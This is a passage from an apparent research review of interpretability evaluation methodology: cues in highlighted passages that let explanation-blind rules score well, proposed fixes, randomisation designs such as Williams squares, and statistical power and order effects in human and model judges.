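The uncertain part is the random seed, the number from which a computer generates a sequence of "random" numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In the version Chen used, the pipeline reset the seed to 22 each time, so a latent's non-activating passages all had marks in the same slots, which almost never included the centre. If those marks had fallen evenly at random, the centre rule would have averaged 0.880, still above 0.838, but it would have beaten the model judges in only 523 of the 1,001 runs.

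A second rule counted the marks and didn't depend on the seed. Activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6. According to Neuronpedia's description of the test, the proportion of marked tokens is the same in both, but the code Chen examined used a different threshold for each. In activating passages, it marked only tokens with at least 30% of the peak activation. To set the number of marks in non-activating passages, it counted every token with activation above zero, took the average and rounded up. Since all of a latent's non-activating passages had the same number of marks, a rule could answer "yes" to any passage with a different number.

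Chen also tested newer runs for Gemma 2 2B and items built with delphi, EleutherAI's current software:

| Fuzzing items | Rule that checks one token | Rule that counts marks | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 1,001 runs | 0.979 | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | 0.552 | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| delphi, default settings | 0.978 | 0.944 | – |

In the Gemma runs, the peak could be anywhere in a longer passage, so the centre rule did little better than guessing, but the number of marks still revealed the answer. In delphi, every non-activating passage had a mark on the 25th of its 32 tokens, but only 4.3% of activating passages did. The rule for delphi was therefore to answer "no" whenever that token had a mark. *SAEBench* doesn't have this problem because its detection test shows passages without marks.

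### How much the marks alone can reveal

Chen gives an upper limit on what any rule can score from the marks alone. If P₊ is the probability that the rule answers "yes" to an activating passage, and P₋ is the same for a non-activating passage, then

balanced accuracy = ½ × (P₊ + 1 − P₋) = ½ × (1 + P₊ − P₋)

The difference P₊ − P₋ can't be larger than the total variation distance between the two sets of mark patterns. This distance, written TV, is 0 when each pattern is equally common in activating and non-activating passages, and 1 when the two kinds of passage have no patterns in common. So

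balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

Suppose the marks differ only in that the centre is marked in 90% of activating passages and 10% of non-activating ones. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.8. The best score possible from the marks alone is 0.9, achieved by calling a passage activating whenever its centre is marked. If each pattern of marks is equally common in both kinds of passage, every rule that uses only the marks scores 0.5, and a judge can do better only by reading the text.

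### A cue in the order of the passages

In simulation scoring, the order of the passages can reveal which ones activate a neuron most strongly. The data that OpenAI released with its GPT-4 simulator lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages before the others. Chen wrote a rule that predicts 1 for every token in the first five passages and 0 for every token in the rest. Across 400 neurons, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

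The rule works because the score pools tokens from all the passages. Suppose two four-token passages have activations 0, 8, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0. Predicting 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gives a correlation of 0.38, even though these predictions don't identify which token activated the neuron.

GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this cue. Chen also devised the rule after looking at the data, which makes the rule's score somewhat optimistic. The result mainly shows that a simulation score of 0.2 can come from knowing which passages are active overall, without finding the right tokens within them.

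### Whether the cues changed the results

Chen tested whether judges followed the centre cue by looking at items where the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The stored runs for another 50 latents contained only 16 such items per judge, 11 activating and 5 non-activating. The three model judges accepted 9, 9 and 10 of the 11 activating passages and rejected all 5 non-activating ones, so each agreed with the cue on at most 2 of the 16 items.

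This is some evidence that the judges were reading the explanations, but 16 items are too few to rule out a weaker influence. It's also unclear whether the judges used the number of marks. They were more accurate on latents where the counting rule was more accurate (Spearman correlations of about 0.3), but this could also happen if sharply defined latents are easier for both the judges and the rule.

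Chen then tested whether the centre cue changes the ranking of latents, using simulation and a commercial model called Jev. Jev scored 49 latents on the stored passages and again on ordinary text cut at random points. Its average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.732. Its scores on the stored passages correlated less strongly with the centre rule, at 0.512, so Chen concluded that the test did not show that the cue reorders latents.

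The cue may have caused only part of the drop in the average, since the new passages were also longer and more of them were non-activating. The test could also miss a moderate change in the ranking. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed real scores with the effect of the cue, it did not detect a problem until the cue made up 60% of the mix.

Another of Chen's experiments shows what a judge could learn from many such items. A small model trained on stored passages from 360 latents scored 0.526 on simulation for new latents. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that score. It may have learned which words tend to activate latents in general and where the peak usually falls, but it couldn't have learned what any of the new latents meant.

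### Repairs

Chen proposes a separate fix for each cue. The tester removes the centre cue by cutting passages at random points, so that the peak can fall anywhere. The centre rule's simulation score was 0.003 on passages Chen built this way. Joining several stored passages didn't work, because a rule given the centre of each piece still scored 0.496.

The tester can remove the cues in the marks by marking each non-activating passage at the same positions as a randomly chosen activating passage of the same length from the same latent. Both kinds of passage then have the same distribution of marks, so TV is 0 and a rule that uses only the marks has an expected score of 0.5. Chen derived this fix mathematically but didn't build or test it.

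For simulation, Chen recommends also reporting the correlation within passages, which shows whether the judge found the right tokens. A rule that gives every token in a passage the same value gets no credit on this measure.

For any test, researchers can report the best score from a rule that ignores the explanation, and the judge's score when explanations are swapped between latents. On the randomly cut passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with swapped ones, so it was using the explanations.

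### What the marks reveal in an intruder trial

Marks can also reveal the answer in an intruder task. Jedryszek and Crook found that when they matched only the number of marks and placed the intruder's marks at random, the four genuine examples still had their peaks in the centre. A rule that picked the example with an unmarked centre was right in 80.4% of trials, and they report that the model judge picked up this cue. A model can do this in a fresh context because the odd one out is visible within the trial.

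Paulo and Belrose give the intruder the average number of marks in the activating passages, rounded down. If the average covers the four passages in the trial, someone who knows this rule can sometimes eliminate passages without reading them:

| Marks on the activating passages | Marks on the intruder | Passages that fit the rule | Accuracy from guessing among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
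| 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

The middle row matches the invented trial about leaving a job. Neither passage with two marks can be the intruder, because the other four passages would then average 1.25 marks, which rounds down to 1. The cue is useless for latents that always activate on exactly one token, and strongest for latents whose number of active tokens varies a lot.

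Paulo and Belrose knew the marking rule from the start, but a person who didn't could learn this kind of cue over a session, even without feedback. In easy trials, the meaning of the passages makes the intruder obvious, so the person can notice what its marks look like. After enough of these trials, they might realise that the intruder never has the most marks and use this to guess in hard trials. Mixing trials on different latents wouldn't prevent this, because the marking rule is the same for every latent.

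A model that gets each trial in a fresh context can't learn such a cue from earlier trials. It could learn the cue only from the worked examples in its prompt, if their intruders follow the same pattern. Both points are inferences from the design of the task. Neither Paulo and Belrose nor Chen tested whether people learn such a cue over a session, or whether a model learns one from worked examples.

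The effect on scores could be large enough to matter. Suppose a person and a model both recognise the intruder by its meaning in half of the trials. In the other half, the model guesses among all five passages and the person can always narrow the choice to three. The model would then score 60% overall and the person 67%. On a latent with no recognisable pattern, the person would score 33% instead of 20%, which would put the latent above Paulo and Belrose's cut-off for uninterpretable latents.

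Chen's fix for marks should work here too. If the intruder's mark positions come from another activating passage of the same latent and decile, its marks follow the same distribution as those of the other four passages. A judge who looked only at the positions of the marks would be right 20% of the time. The judge could still notice that the intruder's marked words don't fit with those in the other passages, but the task is meant to measure that.

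## Which randomisation schemes reduce order and memory effects?

Showing each person each feature once is the only common scheme that stops people from remembering a feature from earlier trials. Most other schemes change the order of trials, which can keep practice, fatigue and recent items from favouring particular features. But someone who sees a feature 15 times can still learn what it responds to.

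| Scheme | What it removes | What it only averages out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random interleaving | Long runs on one feature | Practice, fatigue, effects of the preceding item | Almost none |
| Minimum gap between repeats | Immediate repeats | The same as interleaving | A less random order |
| Separate random order per person | One order's bias, shared by everyone | Effects of position and neighbours | Almost none |
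| Random, hidden deciles | Knowledge of how strong the examples are | Help from strong examples seen earlier | Uneven coverage of the deciles |
| Hiding a feature's source | Knowledge of the network or method | Nothing | Some preparation |
| Latin square | Unequal positions | Effects of the preceding item, if the tester relabels the features at random | As many orders as features |
| Williams square | Unequal positions and unequal neighbours | Effects from further back, with the same relabelling | As many orders as features, or twice as many |
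| Each feature once per person | Memory of the feature | Differences between people | More people |

### Random interleaving

Suppose one person judges 56 features 15 times each. If they finish each feature before starting the next, 14 of the 15 trials on each feature come straight after another trial on that feature. That makes 784 immediate repeats in 840 trials.

A full shuffle cuts this to about 14. Any trial after the first is equally likely to follow any of the other 839, and 14 of those are on the same feature, so

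expected immediate repeats = 839 × 14/839 = 14

Shuffling doesn't change how often the person sees each feature. In both arrangements, 784 of the 840 answers come after at least one earlier trial on the same feature. Shuffling makes the gaps between those trials longer, but a feature still comes back within 38 trials about half the time, and about 130 of the 784 returns come within ten trials.

Interleaving therefore reduces memory effects only if people forget a feature between its trials. In the invented learning curve from earlier, accuracy depends only on how many times people have seen the feature, so a feature that they judge correctly half the time on the first trial would average 0.70 over 15 trials, whether or not those trials are interleaved. Spacing out the trials could even help people remember a feature, as spacing out revision helps students.

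Interleaving works much better against practice and fatigue. Suppose tiredness lowers accuracy steadily by 10 points over the session. If the tester groups the trials by feature, the last feature scores almost 10 points lower than an equally clear feature at the start. Shuffling spreads each feature's trials over the whole session, so tiredness typically shifts a feature's score by less than 1 point relative to the average. Shuffling also varies which feature comes just before each trial, so the effects of neighbouring items tend to average out.

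Paulo and Belrose picked a feature at random for each trial, which may be one reason why some features in their human baseline got 8 trials and others up to 20. With 840 trials and 56 features, this method gives most features between 7 and 23 trials rather than exactly 15. A tester can avoid this imbalance by preparing 15 trials for each feature and shuffling the whole set.

### A minimum gap between repeats

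A tester can prevent most immediate repeats by arranging the trials in rounds, each with one trial on each of the 56 features in a new random order. A feature can then follow itself only where two rounds meet. A session has 14 such joins, each with a 1 in 56 chance of a repeat, so on average a repeat happens once in every four sessions.

A slightly stricter version guarantees at least 28 other trials between any two trials on the same feature. The tester splits the features into two halves and always puts the same half in the first 28 places of each round. The split should differ from person to person, because features in the same half follow each other more often than they follow features in the other half.

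Repeating one fixed order 15 times would guarantee the longest possible gap between trials of the same feature, which is 55 other trials. It would still be a poor choice, because each feature would always follow the same neighbour. If that neighbour made the feature look worse by comparison, averaging over more trials would not remove the effect. People might also learn to predict which feature comes next.

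It's hard to know how long a gap is enough. Two of the Estonian raters recognised some texts after four months, although they had forgotten the scores they had given. A gap of 28 trials might last only ten minutes. It probably prevents someone from relying on the exact wording of the last trial, but not from recognising a theme.

Rounds make it even harder to separate memory from general practice, because everyone sees every feature for the third time in round 3. The tester can solve this by holding back half of the features until the middle of the session. A practised person then judges some features for the first time and others for the eighth or ninth time, so a difference between the two sets of features would point to memory.

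### A separate random order for each person

If everyone gets the same shuffled order, the same feature comes last for everyone. Suppose 30 people each judge 40 features once, and their accuracy falls by 10 points over the session. With one shared order, the last feature scores 10 points lower than it would have in first place, and recruiting more people doesn't reduce that gap. With a separate random order for each person, the typical error from this decline is about half a point.

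Mathur and colleagues found this problem in translation ratings, where averaging the scores of 15 workers who had seen the same order left most of the bias in place. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, make the same point about language models that judge items in batches. If a tester reuses one random order for every batch, the average scores settle on values that depend on that order. Adding batches makes the averages more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

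A tester comparing several judges should use many orders but can give every judge the same ones. Li and Ding gave three language models the same 30 research proposals in the same 200 random orders, so differences between the models couldn't come from one having had more favourable orders.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test close to feature interpretation in which the order of presentation varied at random between participants. The 73 participants looked for an intruder among images that an interpretability method had grouped by concept. The intruder belonged to the same class of object but to a different concept. Everyone judged both broad concepts and narrower sub-concepts, so neither kind could look easier just because more skilled people had judged it.

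### Random and hidden deciles

The order of a feature's own trials matters if the person remembers them. In the earlier example, remembering the resignations made the museum passage easier to spot. To address this, Paulo and Belrose drew deciles at random and kept them hidden.

Random deciles average out this effect over many latents but don't remove it. If each latent has one trial per decile, the strongest decile comes before the weakest for about half of the latents. Human accuracy on weak deciles is then averaged over people who had already seen the clearest examples and people who had not.

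Hiding the decile has a different purpose, which is to keep people from adjusting their effort to the expected difficulty. A person who knows that the examples are weak may give up sooner or look harder for a subtle pattern. Even with the decile hidden, people can sometimes guess from the passages that a trial will be difficult.

Drawing deciles at random covers them unevenly. With 15 trials on a latent, each decile has a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of never coming up, so on average about two of the ten are missing. With 8 trials, on average more than four are missing. A latent that happened to get several trials from its strongest deciles could look clearer than it is. The tester can even out the coverage without adding trials by shuffling the ten deciles for each latent and using each one once before repeating any.

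### Hiding where a feature came from

Researchers often judge features to compare two networks or training methods. A judge who knows which method produced a feature may expect that feature to be better or worse. The risk is greatest when the inventors of a method judge its features.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) tests whether autoencoders with far fewer learned parameters still find interpretable features. Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, saw 25 features from an ordinary autoencoder and 25 from each of two smaller ones. Mendoza-Smith labelled the features F01 to F75 and did not tell the judges which autoencoder each came from. For each feature, the judges read 15 strongly activating passages and rated from 1 to 5 how well the passages fitted a single theme.

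The ordinary autoencoder averaged 3.59, the moderately reduced one 3.72 and the smallest one 2.83. The labels didn't show which autoencoder a feature came from or how often it activates, so the judges couldn't have marked the smallest one down just because they knew it was the most compressed.

Mendoza-Smith also sampled features so that each autoencoder supplied the same mix of rare and common ones. Otherwise, one autoencoder might have contributed mostly rare features, and a difference in ratings could have come from rarity rather than the method.

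Concealing the source of each feature does not reduce order or memory effects. Concealment can also fail if the labels reveal the source, for example if F01 to F25 all come from the same autoencoder and a person notices that the first 25 features are unusually clear. The tester should therefore shuffle the features before numbering them. The passages may also hint at the source, for example if one method's features activate mostly on punctuation.

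### Latin squares

Random orders give every feature the same position on average, but in a small study one feature may still come late for most people. A Latin square balances positions exactly. It is a grid in which every symbol appears once in each row and once in each column. If each symbol is a feature, each row is one person's order and each column is a position in the session, every feature takes every position once.

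The simplest Latin square for four features shifts the order by one place each time:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If everyone's accuracy falls by the same amount from one position to the next, the decline affects all four features equally and cancels out of any comparison between them. It cancels only approximately if some people tire faster than others, or if tiredness reduces accuracy more for some features than for others.

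This square is a bad choice if the preceding item affects the rating. Feature 2 comes straight after feature 1 for three of the four people, and never straight after feature 3 or 4. If feature 1 is so clear that whatever follows it looks vague, only feature 2 will be rated lower as a result.

### Williams squares

A Williams square is a Latin square in which each feature comes straight after every other feature equally often. For four features, numbered 1 to 4, a tester can start with the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Each further order adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with 4 going back to 1.

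| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

Every column contains each number once, so the positions are balanced. The last column contains all 12 ordered pairs that four features can form, each once.

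The construction works because the steps in the first order (1, 2, 4, 3) are all different. If we count upwards and return to 1 after 4, the step from 1 to 2 is one place, from 2 to 4 is two, and from 4 to 3 is three. Adding 1 to every number keeps the steps the same but moves each to a new starting point, so no number can directly follow the same number twice.

The zigzag works for any even number of features. For an odd number, researchers usually use twice as many orders as features. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of how people explore data, compared three interfaces in all six possible orders. It assigned each order to two of its 12 participants, so each interface appeared four times in each position.

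In the Williams square, features 2, 3 and 4 each follow feature 1 once, so they receive the same penalty for coming after a very clear feature. Feature 1 never follows itself, so it does not receive this penalty and has a small advantage, which shrinks as the number of features grows.

Memory of a repeated feature is a different problem, because it depends on all the person's earlier trials on that feature, however long ago. If four people each take one row of the square, nobody sees a feature twice, but any other four orders would also achieve that. If one person works through all four rows, feature 1 appears in trials 1, 7, 12 and 14, so the person has already seen it three times before trial 14.

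In this case, the square repeats each feature the same number of times, so people get equal chances to learn each one. But it doesn't equalise what they learn, because memory helps more with some features than with others.

The square also doesn't guarantee balance for effects from two or more items back. These effects may be common in model judges that rate several items in one prompt. When Li and Ding modelled judges' verdicts on research proposals, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts depended on the previous verdict. For GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the statistical model they selected included the previous three verdicts.

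For studies that use several squares, Li and Ding randomly reassign the items to the numbers for each square. In the square above, the first order includes feature 2, then 4, then 3. If the tester reused the same square, this sequence would occur in every set of four people. Reassigning the numbers varies these longer sequences, so their effects tend to average out.

A tester can also use a Williams square to order the options within a prompt. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked language models to choose among ten approaches to therapy for each of 15 written cases. It ran each case three times in each of ten balanced orders, for 450 runs per model. Doing the same with the 14 passages in a *SAEBench* detection prompt would take 14 orders, and so 14 times as many prompts.

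Balanced orders can also help when a model gets each trial in a fresh context, because the service running the model may change during the test. The first experiment in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used a fixed schedule of calls, so drift over time could have explained the results. A second experiment therefore used the same items in a sequence that balanced both timing and the preceding call.

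Feature studies don't seem to have used Williams squares, perhaps partly because the squares get so large. A square for 56 features needs 56 people who each judge all 56. That is 3,136 answers, whereas collecting 15 answers per feature takes 840. The squares are more practical for comparing a few groups of features. With four autoencoders, each person could do four blocks of ten trials, one block per autoencoder, in an order taken from the table above. Four people would then complete one square.

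### Showing each feature to each person once

Zimmermann and colleagues used the once-per-person design on a large scale in their study of nine image networks. For each network and type of reference image, they needed 30 answers on each of 84 units, or 2,520 in total. They divided these among 63 people, who each judged 40 units:

84 units × 30 answers = 63 people × 40 trials = 2,520

Each unit therefore got its 30 answers from 30 different people. Zimmermann and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 86 units, but 86 would have required 64.5 people, so they used 84.

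Each unit had ten different sets of images, and three of the 30 people saw each set. A unit's score therefore depended less on whether one pair of images happened to be easy.

Technical problems let some workers return despite the ban on taking part twice. Zimmermann and colleagues rejected 10,570 answers for this reason and recruited replacement workers. Anyone who copies the design should therefore check for returning workers rather than rely on the recruitment website to stop them.

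Other rules dealt with inattention. Participants had to pass the practice trials before they could start. The researchers excluded anyone who got more than one of the five catch trials wrong, spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, or finished in less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds. They also excluded people who chose the same position, upper or lower, in more than 90% of trials, which removed the most extreme cases of position bias. Of 133,310 answers, about 76,000 passed all the checks.

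After every trial, participants saw a green frame around the correct image if they had been right and a red one if they had been wrong. A participant might learn from this feedback that a unit responds to feathers, but they would never see that unit again. They could apply only general lessons to later trials, such as comparing textures as well as objects, or checking both sets of reference images before choosing.

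Feedback can still create an order effect, because people who improve at the task will do better on later units. They could also use the feedback to learn any layout cue that all the trials share. The once-per-person rule doesn't prevent either problem, so it works best with a separate random order for each person and test material without such cues.

The design also allows one person to judge two similar features. Two autoencoders trained on different layers of the same network may each have a latent for words about leaving a job. A person who sees both has in effect seen a repeat, even though the latents have different numbers. A tester could make such repeats less common by comparing the latents' activating passages beforehand and giving close matches to different people.

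The main drawback is that the tester needs more people, though the number is manageable for a small baseline. Getting 15 answers on each of 56 latents takes 21 people with 40 trials each. If the tester rejected as large a share of answers as Zimmermann and colleagues did, they would need to recruit about 37 people. Zimmermann and colleagues paid $2.79 per session, but judging five text passages probably takes longer than choosing between two images, so the pay would have to be higher.

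Each person in this plan judges only 40 of the 56 latents, so an easy-going or careless group could affect some latents more than others. Assigning latents to people at random averages this out. A balanced incomplete block design spreads the effect more evenly by having the same number of people judge each pair of latents. With four latents and three trials per person, four people could judge latents 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 3 and 4; and 2, 3 and 4. Three people then judge each latent, and two people judge each pair.

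Differences between people may be fairly small. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) asked people to match features across image networks. They saw reference images for a feature from one network and chose which of two sets of images from another network was more similar. The two sets appeared in random order. The paper used a statistical model of the answers to estimate how much accuracy varied between people and between features.

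If an average person chose the expected set 50% of the time for an average feature, someone one standard deviation better than average would choose it about 55% of the time. For a feature one standard deviation easier than average, the average person would choose it about 83% of the time. If feature tests on text are similar, spreading the trials over many people would add little noise compared with the differences between features that the test is meant to measure.

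## How many answers are needed, and how should order effects be analysed?

Fifteen human answers per feature give only a rough score, but can be enough to rank features that differ a lot. Measuring a modest order effect can take about 2,000 answers, collected in an order that lets the tester separate the effects of memory from those of practice and fatigue. Collecting more answers makes a biased comparison look more certain but doesn't reduce the bias.

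### The error in a single score

If a person finds the intruder with probability p on each of n independent trials, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 65% over 15 trials, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) = 0.12, or about 12 points. A 95% interval runs from roughly 41% to 89%. Halving the standard error would take 60 trials.

It's also hard to rule out guessing with so few trials. A judge who guesses every time has a 6% chance of getting at least 6 out of 15 right, so by the usual 5% standard a latent needs 7 correct answers (47%) to be clearly above chance. With 8 trials, the smallest number in Paulo and Belrose's human baseline, a latent needs 5 (63%).

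Carry-over can make the error larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes independent trials. A person with a wrong theory of a latent may get several trials wrong for the same reason. If the correlation between one person's answers on a latent is 0.1, 15 answers give as much information as 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 6, independent ones. The standard error then rises to 19 points.

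To estimate the average accuracy for a whole autoencoder, it's better to add latents than trials per latent. Suppose that true accuracies vary between latents with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the tester can collect 840 answers. With 15 trials on each of 56 latents, the average has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. With one trial on each of 840 latents, the standard error is 1.6 points, and nobody can remember a latent from an earlier trial. But a single trial gives almost no information about an individual latent, so this plan doesn't suit a study that checks a model's scores latent by latent.

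### How noise limits a correlation

Noise limits how strongly human and model scores can correlate, even if people and the model are equally accurate on every latent. An illustration can use the same assumed mean of 0.65 and standard deviation of 0.25, with 15 human trials and 50 model trials per latent.

The true accuracies have a variance of 0.25² = 0.0625. The noise depends on the average of p × (1 − p) over all latents, which is

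0.65 − 0.65² − 0.25² = 0.165

Dividing by the number of trials gives a noise variance of 0.011 for people and 0.0033 for the model. If the errors of the two judges are independent, their scores rise and fall together only because of the true accuracies, so

highest expected correlation = 0.0625 / √((0.0625 + 0.011) × (0.0625 + 0.0033)) ≈ 0.90

The ceiling is lower with fewer human trials, or with latents that are more alike:

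| Human trials per latent | Ceiling if the standard deviation is 0.25 | Ceiling if it is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Paulo and Belrose found a Pearson correlation of 0.84 between people's accuracies and Claude's. If the first column of ceilings fits their latents, the true accuracies would correlate at about 0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93, so noise could explain much of the disagreement. With only 56 latents, though, the 0.84 has a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 0.90.

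The correlation of 0.87 between their two human judges is harder to explain, because the same assumptions give a ceiling of 0.60 with about four trials per latent for each person. The 40 latents may have differed in accuracy much more than the illustration assumes. The two judges may also have seen the same passages, in which case easy trials would have raised both their scores and hard trials would have lowered them.

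### How much the choice of passages matters

A feature's score also depends on which passages the tester draws. To measure this, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeatedly drew new activating examples for features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 features per model and used Gemini Flash as the judge throughout.

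They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature's score stays the same in every draw, and about 0 if a feature's score in one draw doesn't help predict its score in the next. The equivalent figure for the human scores in the illustration is 0.0625 / 0.0735 = 0.85.

| Test | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
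|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Purity (whether strong activations are specific to the explained concept) | −0.01 | −0.08 |

For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random selections would. A tester might not notice, because average scores were mostly stable and the written explanations stayed similar.

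Averaging several draws makes a score steadier. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of d draws has d × r / (1 + (d − 1) × r). To reach 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues treat as good, detection would need 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Averaging wouldn't help simulation, where the correlation is about zero.

These results come from one judge, one layer per model and a small body of text (10,000 sequences of 32 tokens), so other pipelines may give more stable results. Still, a tester who gives people and a model different passages may mistake a difference between the passages for a difference between the judges. Giving people and the model the same trials prevents this.

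### Getting more from each human answer

Testers need fewer answers if they choose more informative inputs and combine the answers better. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did both for neurons in image networks. Paid online workers saw an explanation, such as "lizard", with 15 images and selected those that fitted it. The explanation's score was the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations over the whole image collection.

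Having three workers label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A random sample is much cheaper but usually misses rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, a random sample of 90 images contains no lizards 91% of the time.

Importance sampling deals with this by favouring images that are likely to affect the score. First, a cheap model called SigLIP estimates how well each image fits the explanation. The tester then selects images with probability roughly proportional to the size of

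(activation − average activation) × (SigLIP estimate − average estimate)

This method mostly selects images that activate the neuron strongly and probably show the concept. To correct for this, the tester divides each answer's weight by how many times more likely its image was to be selected than in a uniform sample, so an image that was 50 times more likely counts 1/50 as much. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, the method reached a similar error with about 30 times fewer images.

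They also used Bayes' rule to combine workers' answers, since workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If π is the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone has looked at it, then after two workers say yes,

P(concept) = 0.87² × π / (0.87² × π + 0.13² × (1 − π))

The result is 98% with π = 0.5 but 31% with π = 0.01, because two false positives are more likely than two true positives when the concept is rare. A majority vote would count both images as certain matches.

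This method needed about five times fewer ratings for the same accuracy, but only when SigLIP supplied a separate π for each image. With π = 0.01 for every image, it did about as well as a majority vote. The reduction therefore comes from adding a model's estimates to the human ratings, so the combined result is not an independent standard for checking a model judge.

In the main study, two workers labelled 90 images for each of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. The best explanation method was trained on SigLIP's labels, and its average score on one network rose from 0.15 to 0.24 when SigLIP also supplied π. The score of a method that used language models rose only from 0.07 to 0.09. The best method ranked first with or without SigLIP's π, but the example shows how using a model in the evaluation can favour methods that rely on the same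 model.

The test with real workers covered only five neurons with clear concepts, so the savings may be smaller for vague explanations. The Bayesian formula also treats workers' errors as independent. If two workers saw the images in the same order and that order led both to the same mistake, the formula would give their agreement too much weight.

### A regression for order effects

A logistic regression can estimate several order effects at once. It models the log-odds of a correct answer, which are 0 when the probability P is 50% and rise as P rises. For person j judging feature i,

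log(P / (1 − P)) = m + fᵢ + gⱼ + a × (k − 1) + b × (t − 1) + c × s

Here m is the overall level, k is the exposure number and t is the trial's position in the session. The variable s is 1 if the correct answer is the same as the person's previous answer, and 0 otherwise. In an intruder task, s is 1 when the intruder is in the slot that the person chose last time.

| Coefficient | If positive | If negative |
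|---|---|---|
| fᵢ | Feature i is easier than average | It is harder than average |
| gⱼ | Person j is more accurate than average | They are less accurate |
| a | Remembering the feature helps | Wrong theories carry over |
| b | Practice outweighs fatigue | Fatigue outweighs practice |
| c | People tend to repeat their last answer | People avoid repeating it |

For example, if a is 0.1, someone who is right 50% of the time on the first trial is right about 60% of the time on the fifth. If c is −0.2, their accuracy falls from 50% to 45% when the correct answer is the same as their previous answer.

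The basic model needs adjustments for an intruder task. Guessing gives 20% accuracy, so the tester can replace P with 0.2 + 0.8 × P', where P' follows the logistic formula. The tester can add a term for the activation decile to account for some trials being harder than others. The tester can also let the parameter a differ between features, because uneven learning would change their ranking.

The regression can't separate effects that the design ties together. With 56 features and 15 trials on each, the main problems are:

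| Design | Problem |
|---|---|
| One person finishes each feature before starting the next | a and b are inseparable, because k and t rise together within every feature |
| One person works in rounds, with each feature once per round | k and t have a correlation of 0.998, so a and b are almost inseparable |
| One person works through a full shuffle | k and t have a correlation of 0.94, so estimating a takes about eight times as many answers as it would if they were unrelated |
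| Everyone judges each feature once, in the same order | b is inseparable from differences between features |
| Everyone judges each feature once, in separate random orders | There are no repeats, so a can't be estimated, but b can |

Holding back some features until later in the session weakens the link between k and t. Even then, under the earlier assumptions, a study would need roughly 1,000 first-sight answers and 1,000 later ones for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain from memory.

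If one person judged each latent, Paulo and Belrose's baseline would contain only 56 first-sight answers, and comparing these with later answers could reliably detect only a gain of about 16 points or more. If two people shared each latent, there would be 112 first-sight answers, and the smallest gain they could reliably detect would be about 12 points. The existing answers could therefore rule out a very large memory effect, but not a modest one.

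### What a similar regression found in model judges

Li and Ding fitted a similar regression to their three models' verdicts on 30 research proposals in 200 shuffled batches.

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came straight after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9). A judge without memory could show a small gap because each proposal appears only once per batch, so excluding a good one leaves a slightly weaker set on average. With 30 proposals, this effect can account for at most 3.4 points.

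The regression avoids that problem by comparing verdicts on the same proposal:

log-odds of acceptance = proposal's quality + β × (previous verdict) + γ × (first in batch) + batch's leniency

The previous verdict is coded 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and "first in batch" is 1 for the opening item and 0 for the rest. For Gemini, the coefficient on the previous verdict, β, was −0.53. If Gemini accepted a borderline proposal 50% of the time after a rejection, it would accept the same proposal about 37% of the time after an acceptance. The raw gap between the two acceptance rates is smaller, partly because lenient batches contain runs of acceptances.

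All three models were less likely to accept an item after accepting another, but the effect of being first in the batch varied between them. In a simulated batch of six equally good items, the statistical model fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts gave acceptance rates of 91% for the first item, 42% for the second, and 51% to 54% for the others. The one fitted to Gemini's verdicts gave rates between 66% and 70% for all six.

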